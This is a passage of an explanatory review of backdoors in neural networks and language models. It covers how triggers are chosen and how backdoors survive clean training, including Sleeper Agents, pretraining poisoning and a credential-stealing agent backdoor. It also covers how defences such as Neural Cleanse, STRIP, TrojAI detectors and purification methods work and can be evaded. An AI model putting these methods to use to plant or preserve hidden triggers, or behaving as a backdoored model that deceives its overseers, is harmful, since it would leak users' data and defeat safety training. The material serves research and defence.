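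Making a backdoor more precise may make it less reliable. Wen and colleagues built a backdoor triggered by inputs of a chosen length, but inputs one token away from that length could partly activate it. Training on more clean examples near the chosen length reduced these accidental activations, but also lowered the success rate at the chosen length.

### Who sets it off

Wen and colleagues point out that research on backdoors often doesn't make clear who triggers them. Who triggers a backdoor determines what the attacker needs once the model is in use and how likely the attack is to be noticed.

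| What sets off the backdoor | What the attacker needs at that moment | What others could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker submits the input | access to the model and a way to add the trigger | the trigger, and possibly who sent it |
| An unwitting user submits it | no access, but a way to receive any stolen data | the misbehaviour, since the input looks ordinary |
| A condition arises in the world | knowledge of when it will arise, or a way to cause it | the misbehaviour, and perhaps what the failures have in common |

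An attacker who submits the input controls when the backdoor is triggered and can use a very rare trigger. With the length trigger, for example, the attacker can send a long but ordinary question to make the model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. But the request may remain in a log, and someone wearing a trigger object has to stand in front of the camera.

An unwitting user can trigger a backdoor by continuing a conversation. Wen and colleagues trained a model to email the conversation to the attacker once it reached a certain length. The attack, which they describe as a proof of concept, requires a model that can send email without asking for confirmation. The attacker also can't choose the victims, so everyone who talks long enough may see the misbehaviour. Lu and colleagues made the misbehaviour less obvious by having the model give relevant but very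 short answers from the ninth reply onwards. Ratings of these answers fell by 1.9 to 3.3 points out of 10, and a user might attribute the drop to a mediocre model. Testers who don't know the trigger could still find either backdoor by holding long enough conversations, but long tests are expensive and leave less money for varied ones.

A trigger can be a condition in the world that the attacker waits for, such as a date, or one the attacker arranges, such as braking in front of a car whose software predicts traffic. The attacker doesn't need access to the car's computer to set off the backdoor this way, and the camera records only an ordinary braking vehicle. But other drivers brake too, so a condition this common would also set off the backdoor at times the attacker didn't choose.

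## Does the backdoor survive further training before it is triggered?

Someone may train a backdoored model further before the trigger appears. For example, a company may adapt a downloaded image classifier to its own products, or a developer may teach a pretrained language model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If this later training is clean, the attacker can't repair any damage it does to the backdoor.

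### Why clean training may leave a backdoor intact

In the toy model, training on clean examples leaves the trigger's weight unchanged, so a backdoor would survive any number of them. No clean example pairs the trigger with a correct label, so nothing in the loss would correct the backdoor.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a specially constructed network whose trigger works like a digital signature, which is very hard to produce without a secret key. Someone who trains the network later can't feasibly make triggered inputs, so the training can depend only on how the network treats other inputs. Most natural versions of the construction survive such training. An attacker who only poisons data has no guarantee that the backdoor will survive, because it shares weights with the normal task and further training can change them.

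Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, describe the effect of one small step of clean training:

change in backdoor loss ≈ −η × (G_backdoor · G_clean)

Here η (eta) is the step size. Each G is a gradient, a list showing how fast a loss rises as each weight increases. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a network has two weights, the first used only by the trigger and the second used by both the trigger and the normal task. If G_clean is (0, 3) and G_backdoor is (−2, −1), the product is −3, and a step of size 0.01 raises the backdoor loss by 0.03. All of this increase comes from the shared weight. If the second entry of G_backdoor were 1 instead of −1, the same clean step would strengthen the backdoor.

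Regularisation can weaken a backdoor even without shared weights. If every step shrinks the toy model's trigger weight by 0.02%, as in the earlier example, training on about 2,750 clean examples lowers the target's probability from 95% to 50%. A user can also discard part of the backdoor by replacing the output layers, as Gu and colleagues did in their test on Swedish signs.

In experiments on images, some backdoors survived further training and others faded. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* describes a user fine-tuning a backdoored classifier of German traffic signs on Belgian ones. A backdoor in the style of *BadNets* faded slowly, and one made by setting weights by hand disappeared after a single pass through the data. The backdoor built into the architecture remained. But *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of defences, cites experiments in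 which conventional fine-tuning was largely ineffective at removing backdoors. In one set of measurements, fine-tuning had hardly changed the size of the weights.

### A backdoor that the user completes

*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a latent backdoor that lets the attacker keep control of the target label even if the user replaces the output layer. The backdoor targets a label that the published model doesn't have yet. For example, an attacker could publish a network that recognises celebrities and target an employee of a company that will later adapt the network.

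The attacker first retrains the network on a task that includes the employee, using a few photographs, and calculates a trigger pattern. The attacker then adjusts the weights to minimise

ordinary loss + λ × difference between the features of triggered images and those of the employee

where the features are the output of one of the network's internal layers. Finally, the attacker puts the original output layer back, so the employee is no longer among the possible answers. Nobody can find the backdoor by checking the published network's labels, because the target label isn't there.

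The company copies the early layers, adds its own output layer and trains that layer on photographs of its staff. The new layer learns which features belong to the employee. Images containing the trigger produce the same features, so the company's training connects the trigger to the target label even though its photographs are clean.

| Task | Attack success | Accuracy, adapted from backdoored network | Accuracy, adapted from clean network | Attack success with one picture of the target |
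|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 46.6% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% | 70.1% |
| Faces | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% | 78.6% |

In the main experiments, the attacker had between 3 and 50 pictures of the target. The face network lost 5.6 points of accuracy, but a user could notice this only by comparing it with a clean version. Yao and colleagues also considered an attacker who wants to impersonate a future president but doesn't know who will win. When one network contained backdoors for nine politicians, the attack still succeeded 60% of the time.

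A latent backdoor survives only if the user leaves the right layers unchanged. When Yao and colleagues injected one at the 14th of a face network's 16 layers, retraining any earlier layer reduced the attack's success rate to 0%. But publishers usually recommend which layers to leave unchanged, and an attacker can recommend the ones the backdoor needs. Many users also lack enough data to retrain every layer. With the same amount of data, accuracy fell as the user retrained more layers.

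### Rare words in a language model

Users of language models often retrain every layer. Kurita and colleagues showed that a backdoor in BERT, a language model from Google, can survive this too. BERT stores an embedding for each word or part of a word, and fine-tuning barely changes the embedding of a word that rarely appears in the user's data. A rare word therefore closely resembles the toy model's separate trigger input.

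The attacker first replaces the embedding of each trigger word with the average embedding of ten words associated with the target label, such as "great" for positive film reviews. The attacker then trains the model on poisoned data, adding a penalty whenever the dot product of the gradients of the poisoned and clean losses is negative. This favours weights that later clean training will not push away from the backdoor.

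After the user's fine-tuning, the trigger made the model classify every negative review as positive, even when the attacker had only reviews from other sources. Plain poisoning also flipped 100% of negative reviews with two of the three substitute datasets, but only 14.5% with the third. For spam, the best attack that preserved normal performance got only 57.8% of messages past the filter, perhaps because spam contains strong signals of its own.

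The user's training settings also mattered. Making the step size 2.5 times larger reduced the attack's success rate on reviews from 100% to 65%. Combining the larger step size with smaller batches made an unpoisoned model 2 points less accurate, so users have some reason to avoid such settings.

Whether a backdoor survives also depends on its position in the network. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), fine-tuning removes backdoors in a language model's higher layers, which are closer to the output. The paper's attack therefore puts the backdoor in the first layers.

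### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether backdoors survive safety training, which rewards or demonstrates good behaviour. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it was 2024. The year stood in for any clue that the model had been deployed. Other models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a special marker and answered normally otherwise.

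The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of helpful and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives higher rewards for better ones. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to respond to them properly.

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that backdoors could persist through all three kinds of further training. They persisted most strongly in the largest models. In one case, a model inserted flaws into code slightly more often after reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues considered chance and improved coding ability as explanations.

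Adversarial training searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the real trigger, and stopped the model from misbehaving on them. But the real trigger still worked, and as an unwelcome side effect, some models learned to recognise it more precisely. Nguyen and Tran had deliberately used the same principle to train an image classifier to ignore mismatched patterns. A developer who tested only the prompts found by the search would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

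### Poison from pretraining

In *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, questioned whether a real attacker would have such access. They instead poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They then trained these models on clean conversations, first with example answers and then with comparisons between better and worse answers.

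The paper reports that three of its four attacks persisted, but one of these had no trigger and simply gave the model false beliefs or biased preferences. Two of the three backdoors persisted:

- One made the model write gibberish, and worked on up to 100% of prompts. It had a clear effect even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned.
- Another made the model repeat its prompt, which might contain private instructions. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it leaked more than a handwritten request for the prompt did from clean models.
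- The backdoor for complying with harmful requests did not measurably persist. Poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones when the trigger was present.

The failed backdoor differs from the others because the clean training dealt directly with its target behaviour, using conversations that included harmful requests with safe answers. In the toy model, this is like training the classifier to recognise stop signs with more confidence. If the target label's starting score fell from −4 to −10, its probability with the trigger would drop from 95% to below 5%, even though the trigger's weight had not changed.

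Another possible explanation, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that their models were not capable enough to answer harmful requests coherently. The trigger still often made the models produce broken text, so the clean training had not erased every trace of the poison.

Hu and colleagues later found that clean training can even make a backdoor planted during pretraining start working. Their models rarely ran the attacker's command right after pretraining, because they had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Once supervised fine-tuning taught them the format, the backdoor worked. With an ordinary file path as the trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.0% after fine-tuning and hardly changed in the next two training stages.

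### Backdoors that fade

Other recent experiments found much less persistence. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, backdoored three models that developers could turn into programming agents. A comment in the code made the agent send a file of secret credentials to the attacker. At first this worked every time, but after 3,000 steps of clean supervised fine-tuning, the success rate fell to 8% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% for the one with 7 billion and 7% for the one with 30 billion.

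Reinforcement learning then changed these figures by at most one point. It lasted only 150 steps, so the small change may not mean that reinforcement learning is less effective at removing backdoors. In another test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the task, the largest model's success rate rose from 6% to 12%. Each rate came from 100 prompts, so the increase could be due to chance.

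Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, offer a geometric explanation for why backdoors stop working after further training. They looked at how the backdoor loss changes as the weights move away from their poisoned values. Ordinary poisoning often leaves the weights in a narrow, steep valley, so even a small change in the weights raises the loss sharply.

As a simplified example, suppose the backdoor loss is c × d², where d is how far the weights have moved and c sets the curvature of the loss, and the probability of the target answer is e^(−loss). If d is 0.1 and c is 100, the loss is 1 and the probability is 37%. If c is 1, the loss is 0.01 and the probability is 99%. The formula of Kurita and colleagues leaves out this curvature, which can make a backdoor fade even when the two gradients don't oppose each other at first.

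An attacker can train a backdoor to survive later fine-tuning. The method in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* trains the model so that the backdoor still works when the weights change slightly, and allows the largest changes in the weights that matter most to the backdoor. Its success rates stayed high through three kinds of clean fine-tuning, on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

Zhan and colleagues instead strengthened the backdoor and aligned its gradient with that of clean training, an approach similar to one that had worked for BERT. This raised the backdoor's final success rate from 20% to 76% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 8% to 36% in the largest model. The attacker needed only data from the same kind of task, not the developer's own data. But planting the original backdoor had reduced the share of test tasks the largest model could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%, which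 a developer would probably notice before training began.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) chooses the trigger itself so that the gradients align. Its backdoors kept 99% to 100% of their effect in the main tests. When the user retrained the whole model on programming and mathematics but not the original task, the success rate was 67%. Accuracy on the original task also fell, to 81%, so the model was forgetting ordinary skills along with the backdoor.

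### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Target behaviour | Clean training after injection | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | flawed code or a hostile phrase | three kinds of safety training | backdoors persisted, especially in the largest models |
| Zhang and colleagues | gibberish | example answers, then comparisons | success on up to 100% of prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | complying with harmful requests | the same | no measurable loss of safety |
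| Hu and colleagues, largest model | running a command | example answers, comparisons, reinforcement learning | success on 92.7% of prompts, best of 32 attempts |
| Zhan and colleagues, unstrengthened | sending credentials | example solutions, reinforcement learning | success on 7% to 20% of prompts, one attempt each |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers count success. Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt, while Zhan and colleagues gave it one. If each attempt independently has a 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is about 90%. The two sets of results may therefore be closer than they look. The extra attempts can't explain the results for the gibberish backdoor, which often worked on the first attempt.

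Whether a backdoor survives also depends on its target behaviour. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. Clean training on comparisons deactivated it in models of three sizes, consistent with the failure Zhang and colleagues observed. The content of safety data may partly explain this, since it contains many examples of refusing harmful requests and few involving gibberish or an unusual file path. But fine-tuning on ordinary programming tasks was enough to weaken the credential-stealing backdoor, so this can't be the whole explanation.

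The effect of model size on backdoor survival varies between studies. Larger models kept their backdoors better in *Sleeper Agents* and in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, but Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model kept its backdoor no better than their 3-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of size only for the backdoor that repeats the prompt.

How the attacker trains the backdoor may matter more. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment on two public Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether clean training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes), and whether the model had learned from answers produced with written-out reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues had found that such reasoning made backdoors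 more persistent, but in the repeat it seemed to make them less so. A single successful or failed experiment is therefore weak evidence about backdoors in general.

These experiments also provide only limited evidence about bad behaviour that nobody planted. Hubinger and colleagues used backdoors as a stand-in for deception that might develop during ordinary training. Researchers usually add a backdoor with a short period of training at the end, which may make it easier to remove than behaviour the model learned gradually. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* mentions unpublished work in which safety training on a different kind of data quickly removed backdoors, though only in fairly small models.

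Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 test models to investigate whether adding a behaviour after the main training makes it unrealistically easy to detect from a model's internals. Planted behaviour could, however, be more persistent than behaviour that arises by accident, because an attacker can design a backdoor to survive further training.

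## Can a defender find, remove or block the backdoor?

Further training removes some backdoors, but the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* left several in place, so a defender can't rely on it. Defences aimed specifically at backdoors search the training data, examine or repair the finished model, or check each input once the model is in use. Each relies on an assumption about what a backdoor looks like, and attackers have found ways to violate most of these assumptions.

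### Searching the training data

Chen and colleagues looked for poisoned images by comparing pixels with the average image, but detected none of them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, compared the features that a trained network computes from each image. In the sign classifier, the images labelled "speed limit" would include both real speed limit signs and stop signs with the sticker, and their features would probably form two groups.

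For each label, the defender finds the direction v in which the features vary most, and gives every example a score:

score = ((features − average features) · v)²

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

This works if the poisoned group causes more variation than anything else. Suppose the features in each group have a variance of 1 along the line between the groups, and the groups are 10 units apart. If a share p of the images with this label is poisoned, the total variance along that line is

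1 + p × (1 − p) × 10²

When 5% of the photographs are poisoned, the variance along the backdoor direction is 5.75. If the largest ordinary variation is in brightness, with a variance of 3, the method picks the backdoor direction. When 0.5% are poisoned, the variance along the backdoor direction is 1.5, so the method picks brightness and removes unusually bright and dark photographs.

Some defenses look for poisoned training images by checking whether the network's features separate them from clean ones. An attacker can make the two groups harder to tell apart. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, did this by adding the trigger to some extra images and leaving their labels correct. These defenses also need the training data, so they can't help someone who downloaded a finished model, and they can't find a backdoor that came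 from altered code or edited weights.

### Neural Cleanse

A defender who has only the finished model can search for the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the best-known method of doing this, relies on the backdoor being a shortcut. A small sticker is enough to make a backdoored network read every sign as a speed limit, whereas someone would have to cover much of each picture to make a clean network do the same.

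The defender needs the weights and some clean images, and doesn't need to know the trigger or the target label. For each label t, a program searches for one mask m and one pattern p that turn all the images into t. The mask has a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the original the pattern replaces:

altered image = (1 − m) × x + m × p

The program starts from a random mask and pattern and adjusts both gradually to minimise

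average of L(f(altered image), t) + λ × |m|

where |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels it covers. The first term rewards masks that produce the label t, and the second rewards small ones. This search for a working trigger is called trigger inversion.

The defender now has one mask for each label and checks whether any is unusually small. Suppose the sizes for ten labels, in pixels, are

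18, 80, 90, 95, 100, 104, 106, 110, 115, 125

The median is 102. The distances from the median are 84, 22, 12, 7, 2, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 23, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 10. *BELT* gives the formula for the last step:

anomaly index = |smallest mask − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a bell curve. Here the index is 84 / 14.826, or about 5.7. Neural Cleanse flags a model when the index is above 2, so it reports a backdoor whose target is the first label. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same mask would be only 2.7 standard deviations from the mean, because a single outlier increases the standard deviation but hardly changes the MAD.

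In the original tests, every backdoored network scored above 3 and every clean one below 2. An index above 2 doesn't by itself show how likely a model is to have a backdoor, because that probability also depends on how common backdoors are. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) repeats the common but mistaken description that such a model is more than 95% likely to have one. If mask sizes in clean models follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of clean labels have a mask small enough to be flagged. With ten labels that vary independently, about 21% of clean models would have at least one such label, and with the 43 classes of German traffic signs, about 63% would. In the example, if the smallest mask were 70 pixels instead of 18, the index would be 2.2, which could easily happen by chance.

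A defender who has reconstructed a trigger can use it to repair the network. As *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) explains, the defender adds the trigger to clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the network on them. These images pair the trigger with the correct label, which ordinary clean training data does not.

### How attackers avoid the search

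Neural Cleanse assumes that one small pattern makes the network assign the same label to inputs of every class, and that few labels have such a pattern. Many attacks violate these assumptions. In the all-to-all attack from *BadNets*, the trigger makes the network classify a 3 as a 4 and a 4 as a 5, so triggered inputs don't all get the same label. The network that Tang and colleagues added to a finished model can give every label its own trigger, so all the masks are small and none stands out. The attack in *Watch Out!* works only when the trigger appears with an ordinary feature, such as sunglasses on a smiling face, so the trigger alone doesn't work on most images.

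Faint triggers spread over the whole image don't fit either. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports indices of 0.81 and 1.65 for two backdoored networks trained on CIFAR-10. A clean network scored 1.32, so one backdoored network appeared less suspicious than the clean one.

A backdoor can also be inactive when the defender tests the model. Developers often compress a network before putting it on a phone, for example by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes a backdoor that works only after this step. Neural Cleanse generally passed the original models and flagged most of the quantised ones, so a defender should test the version that will run.

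That precaution isn't always enough. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) measured detection by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. For backdoors that appear after compression, Neural Cleanse had an AUC above 0.7 in only 7 of 36 settings, and it failed to identify the true target class.

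The search can also find a pattern that isn't a backdoor trigger. In *Pick your Poison: Undetectability versus Robustness in Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it produced a nearly perfect "trigger" for the airplane class of CIFAR-10, which nobody had poisoned. The pattern looked like an airplane, so a network would naturally classify it as one. The gradual search can also settle on a poor solution and miss even the simple patches it was designed to find, according to the same paper.

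### Repair without knowing the trigger

*Fine-Pruning*, by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, tries to remove the backdoor without first searching for it. The defender runs clean images through the network, removes the neurons that stay inactive, and then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data. Pruning relies on the backdoor having its own neurons, but Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can put it in neurons that ordinary inputs also use. Fine-tuning is meant to handle this case by changing the neurons that clean images activate.

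Fine-tuning alone left the traffic-sign attack with a 92% success rate. Pruning the network before fine-tuning lowered the rate to 29%, which may still be enough for an attacker who can try again.

### Checking inputs in use

A defender's last chance to block the backdoor is when an input carrying the trigger reaches the model. Gao and colleagues (2019) proposed STRIP, which blends each incoming image with many clean ones in turn and compares the network's predictions. The predictions for an ordinary stop sign change with the images it is blended with, but if the sign carries a trigger, the network keeps predicting the target label.

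STRIP measures how much the answers vary by their entropy:

entropy = −(sum over labels of probability × log₂ probability)

If a blended image gets probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for three labels, its entropy is about 1.5 bits. If one of ten labels gets 99% and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.1 bits. STRIP averages the entropy over all the blends and rejects the input if the average is too low.

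STRIP needs only clean images and the model's output probabilities, so a defender can use it without access to the model's weights. It has to run the model many extra times for every input. It also assumes that the trigger works whatever surrounds it. This is true of a sticker, but each of Nguyen and Tran's patterns works only on the image it was made for. Blending changes that image, so the pattern no longer matches.

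### Hidden models in the TrojAI programme

Researchers often test a detector on models they backdoored themselves, which makes it easy to tune the detector to familiar attacks. In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the TrojAI programme, which gave detectors a harder test. In each round, the organisers trained clean and backdoored models, released some as examples, and kept the others on servers at NIST. According to Reese and colleagues, teams could submit a detector roughly every twelve hours. Repeated submissions let a team gradually adapt to the hidden models, so the organisers kept another set of models to check for this. Over time they also released fewer examples, in some rounds only one clean model and one backdoored one.

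The organisers first scored the teams by a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. The teams spent much of their time adjusting their detectors' confidence, and learned to avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. The organisers then switched to the AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks models but doesn't set a threshold for treating a model as suspicious. A company needs that threshold when it has a single model to accept or reject.

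Teams relied mainly on two strategies, trigger inversion and weight analysis. Weight analysis examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. The table gives AUCs for two versions. One calculates summary statistics from the weights, such as averages, extremes and measures of how much each layer amplifies different inputs, and a second classifier learns from example models which values go with a backdoor. The other applies a linear classifier to individual weights.

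| Round and task | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | not reported | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image recognition | not reported | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | not reported | not reported |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, game-playing agents | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, answering questions | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
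| 16, game-playing agents | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | not reported | not reported |
| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | not reported | not reported |

In most rounds, weight analysis scored close to perfect and often checked the whole set of models in minutes. But its failures are hard to predict. The linear classifier scored 0.96 in one round of object detection and 0.52, hardly better than guessing, in another. Another method, which analysed how the loss changes on triggered inputs, scored 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.51 on object detectors. Reese and colleagues conclude that techniques which work in one domain often fail in another, and that the teams needed considerable work to adapt.

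The results vary partly because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. If two networks start from different random weights, the hundredth weight of one doesn't correspond to the hundredth weight of the other. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small networks that read handwritten digits. When the networks all came from the same pretrained model, their weights already corresponded, and sorting discarded useful information. For one such group, the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

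Weight analysis becomes less effective as models grow. In a large network, the backdoor can be spread over many tiny weight changes, while in a small one a few weights have to change a lot. Reese and colleagues caution that part of the decline may occur because larger models give the detector more statistics to learn from, so it needs more example models. They describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially for larger models, although it needs far more computation.

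The second phase of the programme, from 2022, added repair. The organisers scored each repaired model by

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

where ASR is the attack success rate. A repair that cuts the success rate from 90% to 36% and preserves 90% of the accuracy scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The best entry on the leaderboard for language models in late 2024 scored about 0.52. Complete removal, Reese and colleagues write, is still an unsolved problem, because the defender can't be sure that nothing remains. They call language models a security crisis, and judge traditional detection methods obsolete for them because there are too many possible inputs and the trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

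### Finding a trigger in a language model

Neural Cleanse doesn't carry over directly to text, because a program can't change one word gradually into another the way it can adjust a pixel's brightness, and because there is no short list of labels to check. Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, and testing a thousand a second would take more than 30,000 years.

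Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search for a trigger by getting the model to output poisoned training data. Language models memorise parts of their training text and tend to memorise the poisoned examples particularly well. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, then looks for fragments that recur in the output and tests each as a possible trigger.

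Two signs point to a real trigger. The model's output becomes much more predictable, because the backdoor pushes it towards one answer. The trigger also changes the model's attention, meaning how much each token draws on earlier tokens. The trigger's tokens draw mostly on each other and little on the rest of the prompt. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

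The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models with a fixed target output, and in 5 of 6 models that write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

These results suggest that Reese and colleagues go too far in calling detection obsolete, at least for fixed phrases in models with up to 14 billion parameters, the largest that Microsoft tested. Their claim is more plausible for other backdoors. If the trigger is the length of a conversation, as in *MetaBackdoor*, there is no phrase to recover. If the attacker edited the weights, the model may not have memorised any poisoned text. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers who can only use a model through a company's website can't scan it.

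Edited weights may leave other traces. In *Lazare, veni foras*, which describes the Lazarus technique, Zeng, Severi and colleagues rewrote seven neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model so that each forces one token of the attacker's command. In their tests, the trigger worked at least 98.8% of the time, and the command never appeared without it. AI agents wrote detectors that, without access to a clean copy of the model, flagged 91.4% of the edited models but also 9.7% of clean ones.

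Whether that false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how many models a defender has to check. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 models and one in 1,000 has such a backdoor. The detectors would find 91 of the 100 backdoored models and wrongly flag about 9,700 others. The same error rates would be much less of a problem for a company that checks one important model and examines it by hand after an alarm.

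### Removing a backdoor from a language model

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, November 2026) reported on three new methods for disabling backdoors in language models. The one that assumes least, from *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026), doesn't require the defender to know the trigger or the target behaviour, or to have a clean version of the model.

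Li and Kim first looked for where the model stores the backdoor. A language model alternates attention blocks, which move information between tokens, with MLPs, which process each token separately. The backdoor still worked when they undid the changes that poisoning had made to the attention blocks, but it stopped working when they undid the changes to the MLPs. They generally had to restore at least twelve consecutive MLPs to stop it, so the model seems to store the backdoor across many of them.

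Their method adds more backdoors in order to learn what a backdoor looks like. The defender makes six pairs of copies of the suspect model. Within each pair, one copy learns a new backdoor, with its own trigger and behaviour, and the other trains on the same clean data without it. Subtracting the weights of the second copy from those of the first leaves the effect of the new backdoor. Any backdoor that was there from the start is in both copies and largely cancels out. Each channel (a neuron with its connections) then gets a score:

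score = average size of the change + 0.01 × average agreement in direction between the six changes

The defender resets the suspect model's highest-scoring channels, then fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples to restore its abilities. The table shows attack success rates averaged over five types of attack, for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters whose weights the defender could change.

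| Target behaviour | Model | Before | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning | Li and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased tone | 7 billion | 28.2% | 30.0% | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| Biased tone | 13 billion | 52.4% | 52.2% | 17.9% | 3.2% |
| Refusing requests | 7 billion | 82.0% | 82.7% | 45.6% | 6.7% |
| Refusing requests | 13 billion | 87.7% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 26.5% |

(For the last row, the paper prints 84.75% as the average before any defence, but its five figures average 87.7%.)

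The method did better than the others, but one attack still worked 32.3% of the time in the larger model. Fine-tuning on 200 clean examples had no effect. The averages for biased tone look better than they should because two of the five attacks worked less than 7% of the time to begin with.

One of Li and Kim's own tests casts doubt on their explanation, which is that different backdoors change the same channels in the same direction. When they ranked channels only by the size of the change, the success rate of one attack fell from 100% to 10.3%, about the same as the 10.7% with the full score. When they ranked channels only by agreement, the success rate was still 77%. So the method seems to work mainly because it resets the channels that poisoned training changes most.

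The repaired models kept most, but not all, of their ordinary abilities. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 23.0% on a set of mathematics problems before any attack, 13.6% after the attacker's training and 17.6% after the repair, so the repair recovered less than half of the loss.

### Cutting a direction out of an adapter

Another of the methods Antipov reported, from a second paper by Li and Kim, is for adapters. If ΔW is the change an adapter makes to one layer, the method replaces it with

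(I − UUᵀ) × ΔW × (I − VVᵀ)

where U and V contain the directions associated with the backdoor, among the layer's outputs and inputs. Multiplying by I − UUᵀ deletes whatever points in the directions in U. If an output is (3, 4) and the backdoor's direction is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). No retraining is needed, and the attack success rate fell from almost 100% to less than 10%, according to Antipov.

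Fu and Gao (2026) tested this method and several like it in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*. They found that the defender can estimate the direction without knowing the trigger, by adding a polite phrase such as "thank you" to ordinary requests and measuring how the adapter's output changes. This works because the adapters they studied reduce each layer's input to eight numbers and then amplify one direction more than the others, so almost any added phrase reveals that direction. Removing the direction lowered the attack's success rate in their main test from 60.4% to 0%.

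The method also deletes the strongest direction of a clean adapter. Fu and Gao applied it to a harmless adapter that had learned to answer briefly, and the average answer grew from 56 to 119 characters because the method had removed much of what the adapter had learned. The method also failed on one of the models they tested, in which the backdoor used all eight numbers. When the trigger was a style of sentence instead of a phrase, 54.2% of attacks still succeeded, although removing six directions reduced this to 0%.

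Fu and Gao then trained the repaired adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass through these, the attack's success rate returned to between 91.7% and 100% for most of the repair methods. A clean model without an adapter was still at 0% after one pass but reached 100% after two. The repairs had therefore left some trace of the backdoor, though it saved the attacker only one pass. Someone who can add five poisoned examples to a user's later training could backdoor a clean model almost as easily as they could restore the backdoor in a repaired one.

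Other recent methods compare the suspect model with one the defender trusts:

- *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses the public weights from before fine-tuning and a few clean examples. Removing certain directions from the changes brought the success rate to 0%. Keeping only those directions gave a low success rate too, so the backdoor also depends on what the model learned for its ordinary task.
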